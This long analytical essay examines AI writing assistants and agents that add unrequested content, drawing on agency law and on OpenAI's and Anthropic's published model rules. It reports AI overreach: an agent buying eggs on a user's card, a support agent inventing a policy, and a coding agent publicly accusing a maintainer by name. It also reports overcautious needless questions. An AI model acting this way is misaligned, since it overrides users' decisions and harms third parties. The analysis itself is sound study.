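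Manson's case was worse than an ordinary unrequested addition because Copilot changed the description of someone who had not asked it for anything. Manson reported not having known that Copilot could edit other users' descriptions and comments, and being unable to think of a valid use for that ability (TechSpot, 2026). A recommendation added to a colleague's description is also easy to mistake for the colleague's opinion, whereas in a pull request written entirely by Copilot, a reader could at least guess that the tip came from Copilot's maker.

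### Why assistants add too much

GitHub acknowledged that the Copilot tips began with a product decision. It is harder to explain why a language model asked to fix grammar also changes an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. The raters usually cannot know what a writer meant, so they may reward a fuller or more persuasive text even if it departs from the writer's intention. This would fit the finding that the models made essays more emotional and more analytical. But Abdulhai and colleagues studied finished commercial models and did not test this explanation. A proper test would need versions of one model that differed only in this training.

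Vague requests are another likely cause, and some experimental evidence supports this. The models changed the essays less when they had the expert comments, which gave them more information about how to revise each one. Similarly, in the coding-agent benchmark, unrequested actions became more common after researchers deleted a sentence about the agent's authority. But vagueness cannot explain everything, since the models still changed the students' conclusions when told to "fix the grammar", which is a fairly clear instruction.

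A model may also alter things by accident because it writes out the whole document again to change one line. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which would allow them to change only the relevant parts. All four did worse with the tools, although GPT-5.4's score fell by only about three points, to 68.3. This does not rule out rewriting as a cause, because the models often rewrote files even when they could have made small changes. GPT-5.4 wrote out the whole file in about half of its edits. The tools were also basic, and better ones might help.

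Stadler and colleagues' assistant may have suggested only additions because of its design. Its instructions were to help users start, continue or improve their texts, and the completeness estimate rewarded adding more. They propose telling the model to recommend cuts as well, but they did not try this. They compared two versions of the assistant, one with examples of good texts and comments in its instructions. That version made more detailed suggestions, which sometimes led people to add one minor point after another, but the ratings of the texts did not differ significantly between versions.

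Finally, an assistant may add or change things because it has too much other material to draw on. Laban and colleagues tested part of this idea by including related but unnecessary documents with each task. When they removed these documents, GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5 to 77.8, although the difference after two edits was only 0.4 points. They measured damage to the document being edited, but did not check whether facts from the other documents appeared in it. They also did not test an assistant's memory of earlier conversations, which was the source of "I have been ill this week" in the fourth draft to Dana. Researchers could test the effect of memory by giving an assistant the same request with and without a private fact in its memory, and counting how often the fact appears in the email.

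## The arguments for restraint and for initiative

How often an assistant makes unrequested additions does not show whether it is right to make them or whether its users need them. The objections to such additions start with the consequences for the person in whose name the text is written.

### The argument for restraint

1. A text that goes out under a person's name commits that person to its content.
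2. Only that person may decide to take on the commitment.
3. A drafter who puts in unrequested substance makes the decision for them.
4. So the drafter needs their consent.

Readers tend to hold the named sender responsible for a text, whoever wrote it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for the coding tool Cursor that answered customers as "Sam". The agent attributed a login bug to a one-device policy that did not exist. Customers took this for the company's official position, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A company can correct such a claim afterwards, but a sender cannot undo the disclosure if an assistant mentions an illness in an email to a client.

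People regularly let others commit them, so it is too strict to say that only the signer may decide. A purchasing manager can bind a company to a contract that its owner has never seen, but only because the company granted the manager that power. The premise holds if it is amended to "only the signer, or someone they have authorised", and the dispute is then about what the signer has authorised.

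A defender of additions might object that the drafter decides nothing, because a draft is a proposal and the principal can delete any sentence before pressing "send". This is right about a principal who reads carefully. But if the principal doesn't, the assistant chooses what happens by default when it writes an idea into the draft. Dana gets 10 per cent off if the principal overlooks a discount in the draft, but only an email about a delay if the assistant suggests the discount in a separate message and the principal overlooks that.

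The argument therefore allows an assistant to add a sentence without asking first, as long as the principal knowingly approves it before the email goes out. Lim and Neo took a similar view in their instructions for the AI judge in their audit of coding agents. Proposing an extra change without making it counts in an agent's favour, and silence counts against it. Making the change and explaining how to undo it helps only if the action is reversible. A sentence added to a draft is easily reversible until the principal sends the email, but hardly reversible afterwards.

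### Context, privacy and scale

A principal's reasons for leaving something out rarely appear in the request. Someone who asks for an email about a late report without giving the cause of the delay may have forgotten to include it, or may have agreed with a colleague over lunch not to mention it until the client renews the contract. An assistant that can search the inbox may find the cause, but it won't find the agreement. The assistant may also have information the principal lacks, such as the contents of a spreadsheet the principal never opened. That is a good reason to tell the principal about the spreadsheet, but it doesn't show that they want its contents in the email.

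Guessing wrong does more harm when the fact is private. Whether a fact belongs in a message depends partly on who will read it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, give the example of a home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. They work for Wajo, and they tested its personal assistant, Fo, and three general models on errands in a simulated world. In some tasks, the user told the assistant something in private, and the assistant then had to write to a thread that other people would read. The general models, given a one-sentence instruction, avoided leaking the detail in 62 to 82 per cent of runs. Fo did so in 91 per cent, but Wajo designed both Fo and the test.

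Fo's underlying model also wrote private details into its messages, such as a relative's diagnosis, and a separate filter usually removed them before delivery. But in most of the messages it changed, the filter removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property address. These deletions didn't change any graded outcome, though they sometimes left recipients without information they needed. Deleting a requested detail also overrides the user, so restraint can't simply mean writing less.

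Scale adds to the risk. Suppose an assistant drafts ten million emails a day and adds an unwanted promise to one in 50,000, or 200 a day. A user who sends 20 of these emails daily would see such a promise only about once every seven years, and would have little reason to watch for it. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring may be ineffective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

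But scale also multiplies useful additions. If every assistant pointed out when a new deadline falls on a Saturday, many people would benefit. So the number of users doesn't favour restraint by itself, but it does mean that a developer has to judge an addition as a policy for everyone who might receive it, including people who have reasons to leave it out that the developer hasn't anticipated.

Recorded complaints tend to support restraint. Wang and colleagues classified 695 reported incidents with AI agents and chatbots, and in 261 of them the system reached further or did more than the user had asked. In 170 of those, the user was taking part at every step, so being present often did not prevent the problem. Mittal and colleagues counted 498 cases in which agents went outside the intended scope, 276 in which they took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and only 81 in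 which they asked needlessly.

Neither count measures how often these things happen in ordinary use. People report an agent that bought something without permission, but someone who misses a deadline may never learn, and so never report, that their assistant had the relevant letter open.

### The argument for initiative

A man asks an assistant for a friendly email telling his insurer that the claim form will follow in two weeks, but the insurer's letter, which the assistant can open, gives him ten days. A caterer asks for a cheerful description of a dessert to print on a wedding menu. The recipe, pasted into the same chat, contains ground almonds, and the caterer hasn't mentioned allergies. A charity manager asks for a report telling a funder that a programme served 1,400 people, but the attached records list 1,140.

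An assistant that did exactly what these people typed would serve them badly. The argument for initiative generalises from cases like theirs:

1. People delegate partly because they cannot specify everything they need.
2. A good drafter notices things they have missed.
3. Leaving those things out can harm them.
4. So the drafter should put them in.

The first premise is sound, since most requests leave gaps that the assistant has to fill. Sitkoff (2013), writing about the law of fiduciaries, who manage other people's affairs, concludes that simply limiting an agent's discretion is an inadequate answer to the risk that the agent will misuse it. But Sitkoff is discussing actions that the person being represented can only partly observe. An email is much easier to check than how someone manages an investment portfolio, and an assistant unsure about a sentence can usually ask.

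Gaps in the instructions do not authorize every improvement. In an example from Lumen Learning's business law textbook, a hotel manager has implied authority to reorder the stationery but not to rename the hotel.

Assistants often notice what people have missed. A current model with the right document could catch all three problems above. Judging what to do about a problem is a different skill. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software on simulated work lasting several days, in which agents could help before anyone asked. It scored the agents separately on doing useful work and on respecting how far each simulated user wanted them to go. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. An assistant that is very good at spotting a missing allergy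 warning may therefore be mediocre at judging whether its user wants it to add one.

The argument is plainly right about harm in the three examples. The man could lose his claim, a guest could have an allergic reaction, and the charity could lose its funder's trust. But the argument's conclusion goes further than its premises, which show only that the assistant should do something about the deadline. It could do that by telling the man about it.

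### Telling the principal and changing the draft

Agency law separates an agent's duty to stay within its actual authority from its duty to inform the principal. Section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. An agent who learns that a supplier is about to raise its prices should tell the principal, but knowing this doesn't authorize the agent to place an early order.

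An executive can breach both the duty to follow instructions and the duty to inform. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a Delaware court held that Yahoo's chief executive may have breached a duty by failing to follow the board's directives about hiring a second-in-command. The chief executive had also withheld information from the board about changes to that person's pay, which raised the question of whether the chief executive had also breached the duty to inform. Reporting the changes afterwards would not have shown that the board had authorised them.

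A California appeals court drew a similar line in 1993 in *Nichols v. Keller*, which FindLaw reprints. Warren Nichols was injured at a construction site in December 1987 and hired lawyers, who filed a workers' compensation claim. In July 1989 he learned from another lawyer that he could, and very likely should, have sued a third party as well, but the deadline had passed. The trial court ruled for the original lawyers, partly because he had hired them only for the compensation claim. The appeals court found that they did have a duty to advise him. It said that even a lawyer with an expressly limited job may have to alert the client to reasonably apparent problems outside it, because the lawyer is better able to recognise them, but need not take on the extra case.

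An assistant can meet the same standard with a note outside the draft. It could write the email to the insurer as requested and tell the man, "The insurer's letter says the form is due in ten days, and this email promises it in two weeks. Do you want to change the date?" For the menu, the note could include a line about almonds for the caterer to paste in. This is nearly as useful as adding the line directly. It takes the caterer a few more seconds but lets them decide whether the line appears. They may, for instance, already have an allergy card on every table.

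The charity's report is harder, since the sentence needs a number. If the assistant writes 1,400, it helps make a claim that may be false. If it writes 1,140 without saying so, the manager may unknowingly contradict an earlier report to the same funder. Leaving a blank with a note about the two figures avoids both problems. It also makes the manager choose, because a report with a blank in it is hard to send by accident.

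Users of AI agents often distinguish between an unwanted change and a welcome suggestion with the same content, though some people see little difference. Mittal and colleagues place 52 cases in a separate category for agents that exceed their role. In their example, a user wanted recommendations and found that the agent had changed the deliverable. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of intervention: preparing material, suggesting it for review, and carrying it out without further confirmation. When they presented scenarios to 30 people, participants' trust in an agent fell sharply after it went one level too far just once, even when its work was correct. Trust did not necessarily recover when the agent went back to behaving as participants wanted. The study was small and concerned agents in general, so drafting errors might provoke milder reactions, but it suggests that people care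 about more than whether an addition turns out well.

Notes take up the principal's time, however. Olieslagers and colleagues included tasks in which the user would always have said yes. On these tasks, Fo's simulated user had to answer it 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the general models, so much of Fo's caution was wasted. A note that needs no reply takes less time than a question, but six notes on a two-line email would be exhausting. According to the legal treatise that the court relied on in *Nichols*, a lawyer need not mention every possible alternative, only those that could have adverse consequences if the client fails to consider them. If assistants followed the same rule, the insurer's deadline would deserve a note, but an idea for a warmer opening would not.

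### When the principal is out of reach

A note doesn't help if the principal can't see it in time. Legislators dealt with this problem long before email, when an agent abroad might wait weeks for a letter. Article 397 of Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* (1911) lets an agent depart from instructions only if the agent cannot get permission in the circumstances and may safely assume that the principal would have given it. Montana's rule, *When agent may disobey instructions* in the Montana Code Annotated (2013), allows disobedience only if it is clearly in the principal's interest and there is too little time to communicate. Lumen Learning's textbook describes a similar rule that lets an agent, in an emergency, do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss.

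Under the German Civil Code's rules on *Agency without specific authorisation*, someone who looks after another person's affairs unasked must notify that person as soon as feasible and wait for their decision unless waiting is dangerous.

Most drafting assistants will seldom need these exceptions, because when only the principal can send the email, the draft and the note can wait until the principal returns. The problem arises when an agent can send messages itself or the principal has scheduled one. Suppose the man with the insurance claim schedules his email and boards a long flight. The insurer then writes that it will close the file that evening unless it hears that he is still pursuing the claim. Adding "I am still pursuing this claim" would protect him and carry almost no risk for him, and he would almost certainly agree to it. Adding an estimate of the damage would go beyond what the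 emergency requires, because the insurer could hold him to the figure and he can supply it the next day. The agent should tell him what it added as soon as he lands.

These rules also depend on how the emergency came about. If the assistant knew about the deadline on Monday, when the man was at his desk, and did not mention it, he would have good reason to complain on Friday that it had spoken for him. Although it couldn't ask him on Friday because he was away, it could have asked on Monday.

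### When the principal will not read the note

Some principals may skip notes, especially if earlier ones were trivial. One could argue that an assistant working for a caterer like this should put the almond warning straight into the menu, because that is the only place it will do any good. But a caterer who ignores notes may well skim drafts too. The assistant would then be adding text because it expects the caterer not to give informed approval.

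That reply protects the caterer's control over the menu but not the guests. If a note would probably go unread and the possible harm is serious, the assistant should make the warning harder to miss. It can ask about the almonds before drafting, or leave a visible gap where the allergy information belongs. The gap may annoy the caterer, and at worst the menu is printed with "[allergens?]" on it, but even then a guest with a nut allergy has a reason to ask about the ingredients.

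For smaller harms, the assistant can point out the problem clearly once and leave it there. If the person overlooks a clear note that the new deadline is a Saturday, they still have the right to decide what their email says.

### Standing permission

A principal can also agree to additions in advance. If someone tells an assistant to "always list the allergens from the recipe", the allergen warnings in later drafts count as requested. Broad permissions, such as "fix anything you think needs fixing", are harder to judge.

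Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement covers consent to conflicts of interest and similar breaches of loyalty, but its rule is a useful guide here. Consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that the parties could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of their relationship. The agent must also have disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or does not want to know them. "List the allergens" specifies a type of addition, but "Fix anything" leaves the type to the assistant's judgment, and a principal who writes it while correcting spelling mistakes is probably not thinking of discounts.

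Permissions by broad category have the same weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the agent's scripted day included both necessary actions and overreach in three categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things. A blanket permission to send messages would therefore have allowed some of the overreach, and a blanket ban would have blocked some necessary actions. A permission for a drafting assistant needs to name the kind of content as well as the kind of action, for example "you may correct dates against my calendar".

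Permissions also expire. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. A freelancer who has told an assistant to offer payment plans to clients who pay late may not want it to offer one to a client who is now suing them. The principal can also withdraw a permission at any time, and may do so indirectly. Oh and colleagues imagine a developer who lets an agent edit test code without review but, after repeated errors, starts asking to review those edits.

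An assistant can easily mistake a user's behaviour for permission. When a user handed over an email thread, Fo sometimes accepted a meeting on the user's behalf, and no guardrail stopped it. Handing over a thread could mean "arrange whatever is needed" or only "keep up with the replies". An assistant that can't tell which should ask once and remember the answer, because this interrupts the user less than asking about every meeting and is safer than assuming.

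### Additions for the sake of other people

The almond warning mainly protects the guests, who have no say in what the caterer asks for. This weakens the argument for restraint, which is based on the signer's right to decide what they are committed to. A caterer's control over a menu's wording doesn't include a right to endanger the people who eat the food. Under a similar limit in German law, someone acting unasked may disregard the principal's contrary wishes if the principal would otherwise fail to perform, on time, a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest. Many countries require caterers to provide allergen information, so a warning might qualify.

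In most cases, though, the caterer has forgotten the line and will be glad to add it after reading a note. If the caterer refuses, the assistant can decline to write the menu. Declining is better than hiding a warning in the text, because it doesn't deceive the caterer about what they are printing. It may protect the guests less, since the caterer can write the menu without help, so someone who cares only about the guests would have to accept that secret insertion sometimes gives the better result. But if assistants were allowed to insert text secretly, principals could no longer trust any draft, and a caterer who expected hidden changes would have good reason to stop showing the assistant the recipe.

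The charity's manager might likewise insist on 1,400 after learning about the discrepancy. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a second register of participants that the assistant has not seen. If there is clearly no such explanation, the assistant can refuse to write the false sentence. It should not write a true sentence that the manager has rejected and leave it for the funder to find.

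Concern for others can also limit what the assistant tells the principal. The duty to inform in section 8.11 does not cover facts that an agent can reveal only by violating a superior duty to someone else. For example, an assistant that serves a whole office might learn from one employee's confidential messages that she is about to resign. Her manager might want to know this before promising a client that the employee will lead a project, but the assistant should not disclose it in either the draft or a note to the manager.

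### The drafter's own opinions

The case for adding moral or political opinions is much weaker. Suppose a resident asks for a letter to the council in favour of a new bypass, and the draft includes a paragraph about the duty to reduce car travel. The resident hasn't forgotten anything, and leaving the paragraph out would not harm them. The paragraph might make the letter wiser, but the council wants to know what the resident thinks. The argument for initiative is that drafters should serve the needs of the person they are writing for, so it doesn't support additions that serve the drafter's own preferences.

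The number of users matters more here than it does for reminders about Saturdays. If an assistant adds the same opinion to thousands of letters, the council will see what look like many independent opinions, though most came from one model. Some residents may also come to agree with what they have signed. A council can correct for form letters because the wording is identical, but an assistant can word the same opinion differently in each letter.

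Adding balance is no safer than adding an opinion. In a resident's letter supporting a bypass, even a neutral-sounding sentence such as "Critics of the bypass raise legitimate concerns" is a concession that the resident did not make. An assistant should include the critics when asked for a balanced briefing, but make one side's case when asked for that. It can still point out a weakness in the case in a note to the resident, which would help them prepare for the council's reply.

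A speechwriter with a strong objection can raise it with the politician or decline the job, but few people would defend one who slipped the objection into the speech. An AI assistant can also raise an objection or decline, and refusing may be justified when the request is for something seriously wrong.

Some additions reflect values that nobody deliberately chose. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an Asian student at MIT asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In another, a coding agent was supposed to contribute code to a software project. When the project's volunteer maintainer rejected its contribution because an AI had generated it, the agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him by name of discriminatory gatekeeping. Neither the blue eyes nor the accusation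 was something the user could plausibly have needed.

### When the principal is glad afterwards

Principals sometimes thank an assistant for something they didn't ask for. In an incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He was not pleased, but another customer with an empty fridge and a generous budget might have been. The agent would have had the same grounds for buying the eggs in both cases, so the second customer's pleasure would be a matter of luck and would not make the purchase a better decision. In law, too, whether an agent has actual authority is judged as of the moment it acts.

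If a principal is delighted to learn that the new date is a Saturday, their gratitude is still some evidence that they would have agreed to the reminder beforehand and will want similar ones in future. But this evidence is biased, because principals thank an assistant for the additions they notice. A principal who praises "a lovely email" may not have seen the sentence the assistant added about a discount. A principal who would have objected may find out only when the customer pays the smaller invoice.

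An assistant still has reason to ask even when it correctly predicts that the principal will be grateful. The Swiss rule lets an agent rely on the permission a principal would have given only when the agent cannot get actual permission. When the principal is at the keyboard, the assistant can ask and get an answer in seconds. In a genuine emergency, however, the agent may have acted properly even if the principal is angry about it later.

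Thanks can change the scope of the next request. A user who replies "Good catch, always check for weekends" gives the assistant standing permission to add the day of the week to emails to Dana, but not to tell her why the report is late.

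## What AI developers tell their assistants to do

Several companies that make AI assistants have published rules that affect how far an assistant may go beyond a request. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls such documents "model specs" and reports that developers around the world have begun to publish them. Microsoft published its own in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Two that are relevant to drafting are OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which covers the models behind ChatGPT, and *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

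### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can override them implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

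One root-level rule requires the model to respect the letter and spirit of instructions. The model should interpret a user's words in light of the user's likely intent, the context and any history. If the intent is unclear, it should make a safe guess or give an answer that works on several readings, stating its assumptions or asking where appropriate. But it must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague without being asked.

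The instruction "Tell Dana the report will be two days late" does not logically require even a greeting, so the model also needs some idea of what people normally want. OpenAI tells it to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid trivial questions. The Restatement's standard for human agents is similar, but it depends on what a reasonable agent would conclude about this particular principal, whereas OpenAI's default starts from an average person. A consultant who never apologises to clients may therefore get apologies in drafts until the assistant learns of the habit.

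OpenAI sets a stricter rule for complex tasks with real-world effects. The model and the user must share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the model has to stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. Once the scope is agreed, the model must keep to it without exception, even if an action outside it seems good for the user. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the model should tell the user and ask for approval.

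OpenAI's rule is stricter than the Swiss and Montana rules for absent principals. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent could not add "I am still pursuing this claim" to the scheduled email of a man on a long flight unless he had already agreed to changes of that kind. OpenAI compares its approach to the principle of least privilege in software security, which gives a program only the access it needs. A fixed limit is easier to check than a model's judgment about somebody's best interests, but people like the man on the plane will occasionally be worse off because of it.

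OpenAI also does not want the scope to be too narrow, because users who are often asked to confirm trivial actions could start confirming everything automatically.

The rule may not cover a sentence in a draft. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, but here the user will read the draft before sending it. OpenAI's examples of complex tasks include drafting a business plan, but a two-line email is hardly a complex task. OpenAI also suggests storing the agreed scope in a record with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost. An assistant could respect all three limits and still promise Dana 10 per cent off. The record has a free-text field where a user could write "make no offers to clients", but the user would have to foresee the problem.

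### Promotion and the developer's instructions

Another root-level rule, "No other objectives", allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it. OpenAI forbids the model to seek revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, or to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan and mainly wants coding hints and help polishing emails. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. The rule also counts against adding an unrequested paragraph about car travel to a resident's letter supporting a bypass, because persuading the council to reduce traffic is not one of the resident's goals.

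However, the rule would not necessarily prevent promotional lines like the ones that GitHub Copilot added to pull requests, because a developer's instructions outrank the user's. On the face of it, a company that builds an email tool on OpenAI's model could tell it to end every draft with a recommendation for the company's other products. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such instructions. It gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. Competition may discourage restrictions, which users notice and resent, but it does less to discourage an extra line that they overlook.

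Text may also come from software outside the model, which is apparently how Copilot's tips got into pull requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. A model could follow every rule in the Spec while the software around the model inserted an advertisement.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. It retired most of its detailed style guidance and now lets the model adapt its style to what people prefer, but it kept a strong default of approaching questions objectively. A user can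 ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not infer this request merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it revised the spec because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, although this reasoning could have given assistants much more freedom to add things.

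Mowshowitz quotes a passage about what a user would want after thinking further. In it, OpenAI rejects both a purely literal reading of instructions and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it must not treat a decision it expects the user to make as already made. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the user might later regret sending. Under this rule, GPT may warn the user but may not quietly soften the email, because the user has not changed their mind. The rule would also bar an assistant from turning "Tell Sam I won't join the committee" into "I'm not sure I can commit" because it expects the user to reconsider.

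OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The 2025 version of the rule required the model to minimize side effects, prefer reversible actions and avoid bad surprises. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that changing a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, so that defaults do not drift in response to vague cues. Mowshowitz regretted the move, although according to a Claude Opus model he consulted, it changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

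For email, the practical effect probably depends on how an assistant interprets the override. "Send my replies without checking with me" lets the assistant skip the user's check, but it does not authorise any particular content, such as an offer of a discount.

### Memory and the wrong audience

A new section of the Spec, "Consider context carefully", applies most directly to drafting. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article from KIberblick on how the Spec deals with memory, describes the section's main rules. GPT should not use a fact merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the fact is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and not turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, one request for an apologetic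 email to a client does not mean that every later email should apologise.

OpenAI requires "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for a private answer to the user may not belong in an email or a shared document. In its example, a user tells GPT that she is pregnant and, in a later conversation, asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

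The section is less clear about when GPT must tell the user that it has used something from memory. By Mowshowitz's account, GPT should work such information in silently or naturally when it can. According to KIberblick, it should disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. It should also answer fully and accurately if a user asks how it used context. These instructions are compatible. The assistant need not mention that it remembered how Dana spells her surname, but it should tell the user if it pieced together the explanation for the delay from the inbox, because that explanation is uncertain. However, an assistant may be confident about a wrong inference, and the user has no reason to ask about a memory they do not know it used.

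Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 version is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI had set itself a higher standard in March, when it wrote that its examples often use a hard prompt close to an important decision boundary.

The pregnancy example seems open to this criticism. The fact is private, the colleagues do not need it, and the user cannot take it back once they know. Any one of these might be reason enough to leave it out. It would be harder to decide if the user asked for an email to her manager about moving a work trip, and the pregnancy was the reason. Mentioning it could be the only way to get the trip moved, or she might have planned to tell her manager in person next month. GPT should probably ask her, though an assistant could also write "for personal reasons"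 and let her add more.

Easy examples still have some value, because models sometimes get obvious cases wrong. Fo's unfiltered messages, for example, contained private details.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain that rules are predictable and make violations easy to identify, but cannot anticipate every situation. They also worry that training Claude on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when discussing emotional topics even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it to care more about covering itself than about helping. Requiring an assistant to report every word it adds could have a similar effect, producing long lists of trivial changes that protect the assistant from blame but help no one.

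Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal. They also want Claude to consider unstated preferences. For example, a programmer probably does not want Claude to switch to another coding language, even if they would never think to say so.

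A user's deeper aims can justify pointing out a problem without justifying an unrequested change. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it should not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. The constitution's standards for professional conduct similarly include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do, and flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while leaving the final decision to the principal.

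Anthropic's constitution says Claude should give weight to instructions from operators, the businesses that build products on it, and should respect their reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. This raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's ranking of developers above users. An operator may have a reasonable interest in how its email tool works, but the user signs the email.

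Askell and colleagues also say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. This and their preference for judgment might allow Claude to help the man on the plane, which OpenAI's 2025 rule would have forbidden. It is harder to predict what Claude would do, though, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of judgment. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be very serious or judgment may be unreliable. An unwanted apology meets neither condition, but a promise to a client or a disclosure about someone's health might.

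### Controls on OpenAI's dots

Rules for a model's behaviour can also become settings in a product. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously, each on its own computer, and work across the apps a user connects. *Fortune* reported in December that dots can send email and make purchases through users' accounts. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what they may do on their own. Users can set Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. The controls described in *Introducing dots* include access permissions and a way to review and approve actions.

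Like any standing permission, a Custom Rule may be too broad. A rule such as "You may email clients about deadlines" might let the discount through, because the email to Dana is about a deadline. The separate check would catch the discount only if it compared each sentence with what the user had allowed.

OpenAI describes dots as "an extension of you" that keeps looking for ways to help. Such an agent will sometimes find a way to help that its user does not want, and if it has permission to send, it may act before the user finds out.

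### The five drafts under each document

None of these documents discusses an email about a late report, so the entries below are inferences from their rules.

| Addition to the email | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Apology for the inconvenience | Probably allowed, as what an average user would want | Probably allowed, if it suits the user's style | Probably allowed, as an unstated convention |
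| (b) Late survey data as the cause | State the assumption or ask | Disclose the inference or ask | Probably too liberal a reading |
| (c) Discount of 10 per cent | Seek approval first | Suggest it without deciding | Suggest it without adding it |
| (d) The principal's illness | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| (e) Note that the date is a Saturday | State the assumption or ask | Raise it with the user | Point it out to the user |

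The illness is the clearest case under OpenAI's 2026 version because it differs from the pregnancy example only in the medical fact and the audience. The other two columns lead to the same result less directly, since the illness is neither mentioned in the request nor needed to fulfill it.

The discount is nearly as clear for an agent that sends the email itself. If the principal will review the draft, it could be argued that the draft is a way of seeking approval. OpenAI's 2025 rule on scope requires the model to notify the user as well as to seek approval, and a discount in the fourth sentence of an email is a poor notification. But OpenAI wrote that rule for actions, and it does not settle whether putting a sentence in a draft counts as notifying the user.

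The three documents give no real answer about the apology in the one situation where it matters, when Dana and the principal are already arguing about who caused the delay. An assistant that knows about the argument can infer from any of the three that it should be careful, but if it does not know, all three lead it to treat the apology as ordinary politeness.

The note about Saturday shows a different gap. All three documents favour telling the principal about the weekend, but none clearly forbids telling Dana in the same draft. OpenAI's preference for using context naturally might even encourage it. Anthropic's example about bugs is the most helpful because it distinguishes pointing something out from changing the work. But the phrase "not necessarily" still leaves room for an assistant to make the change when it feels sure, which it may do even if it has misread "two days".

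### How far the models follow the rules

Developers acknowledge that these documents describe intended behaviour, and that their models may not always match it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and repeated this in 2026. In March 2026 it gave four reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec, may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, then behave incorrectly in new situations. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

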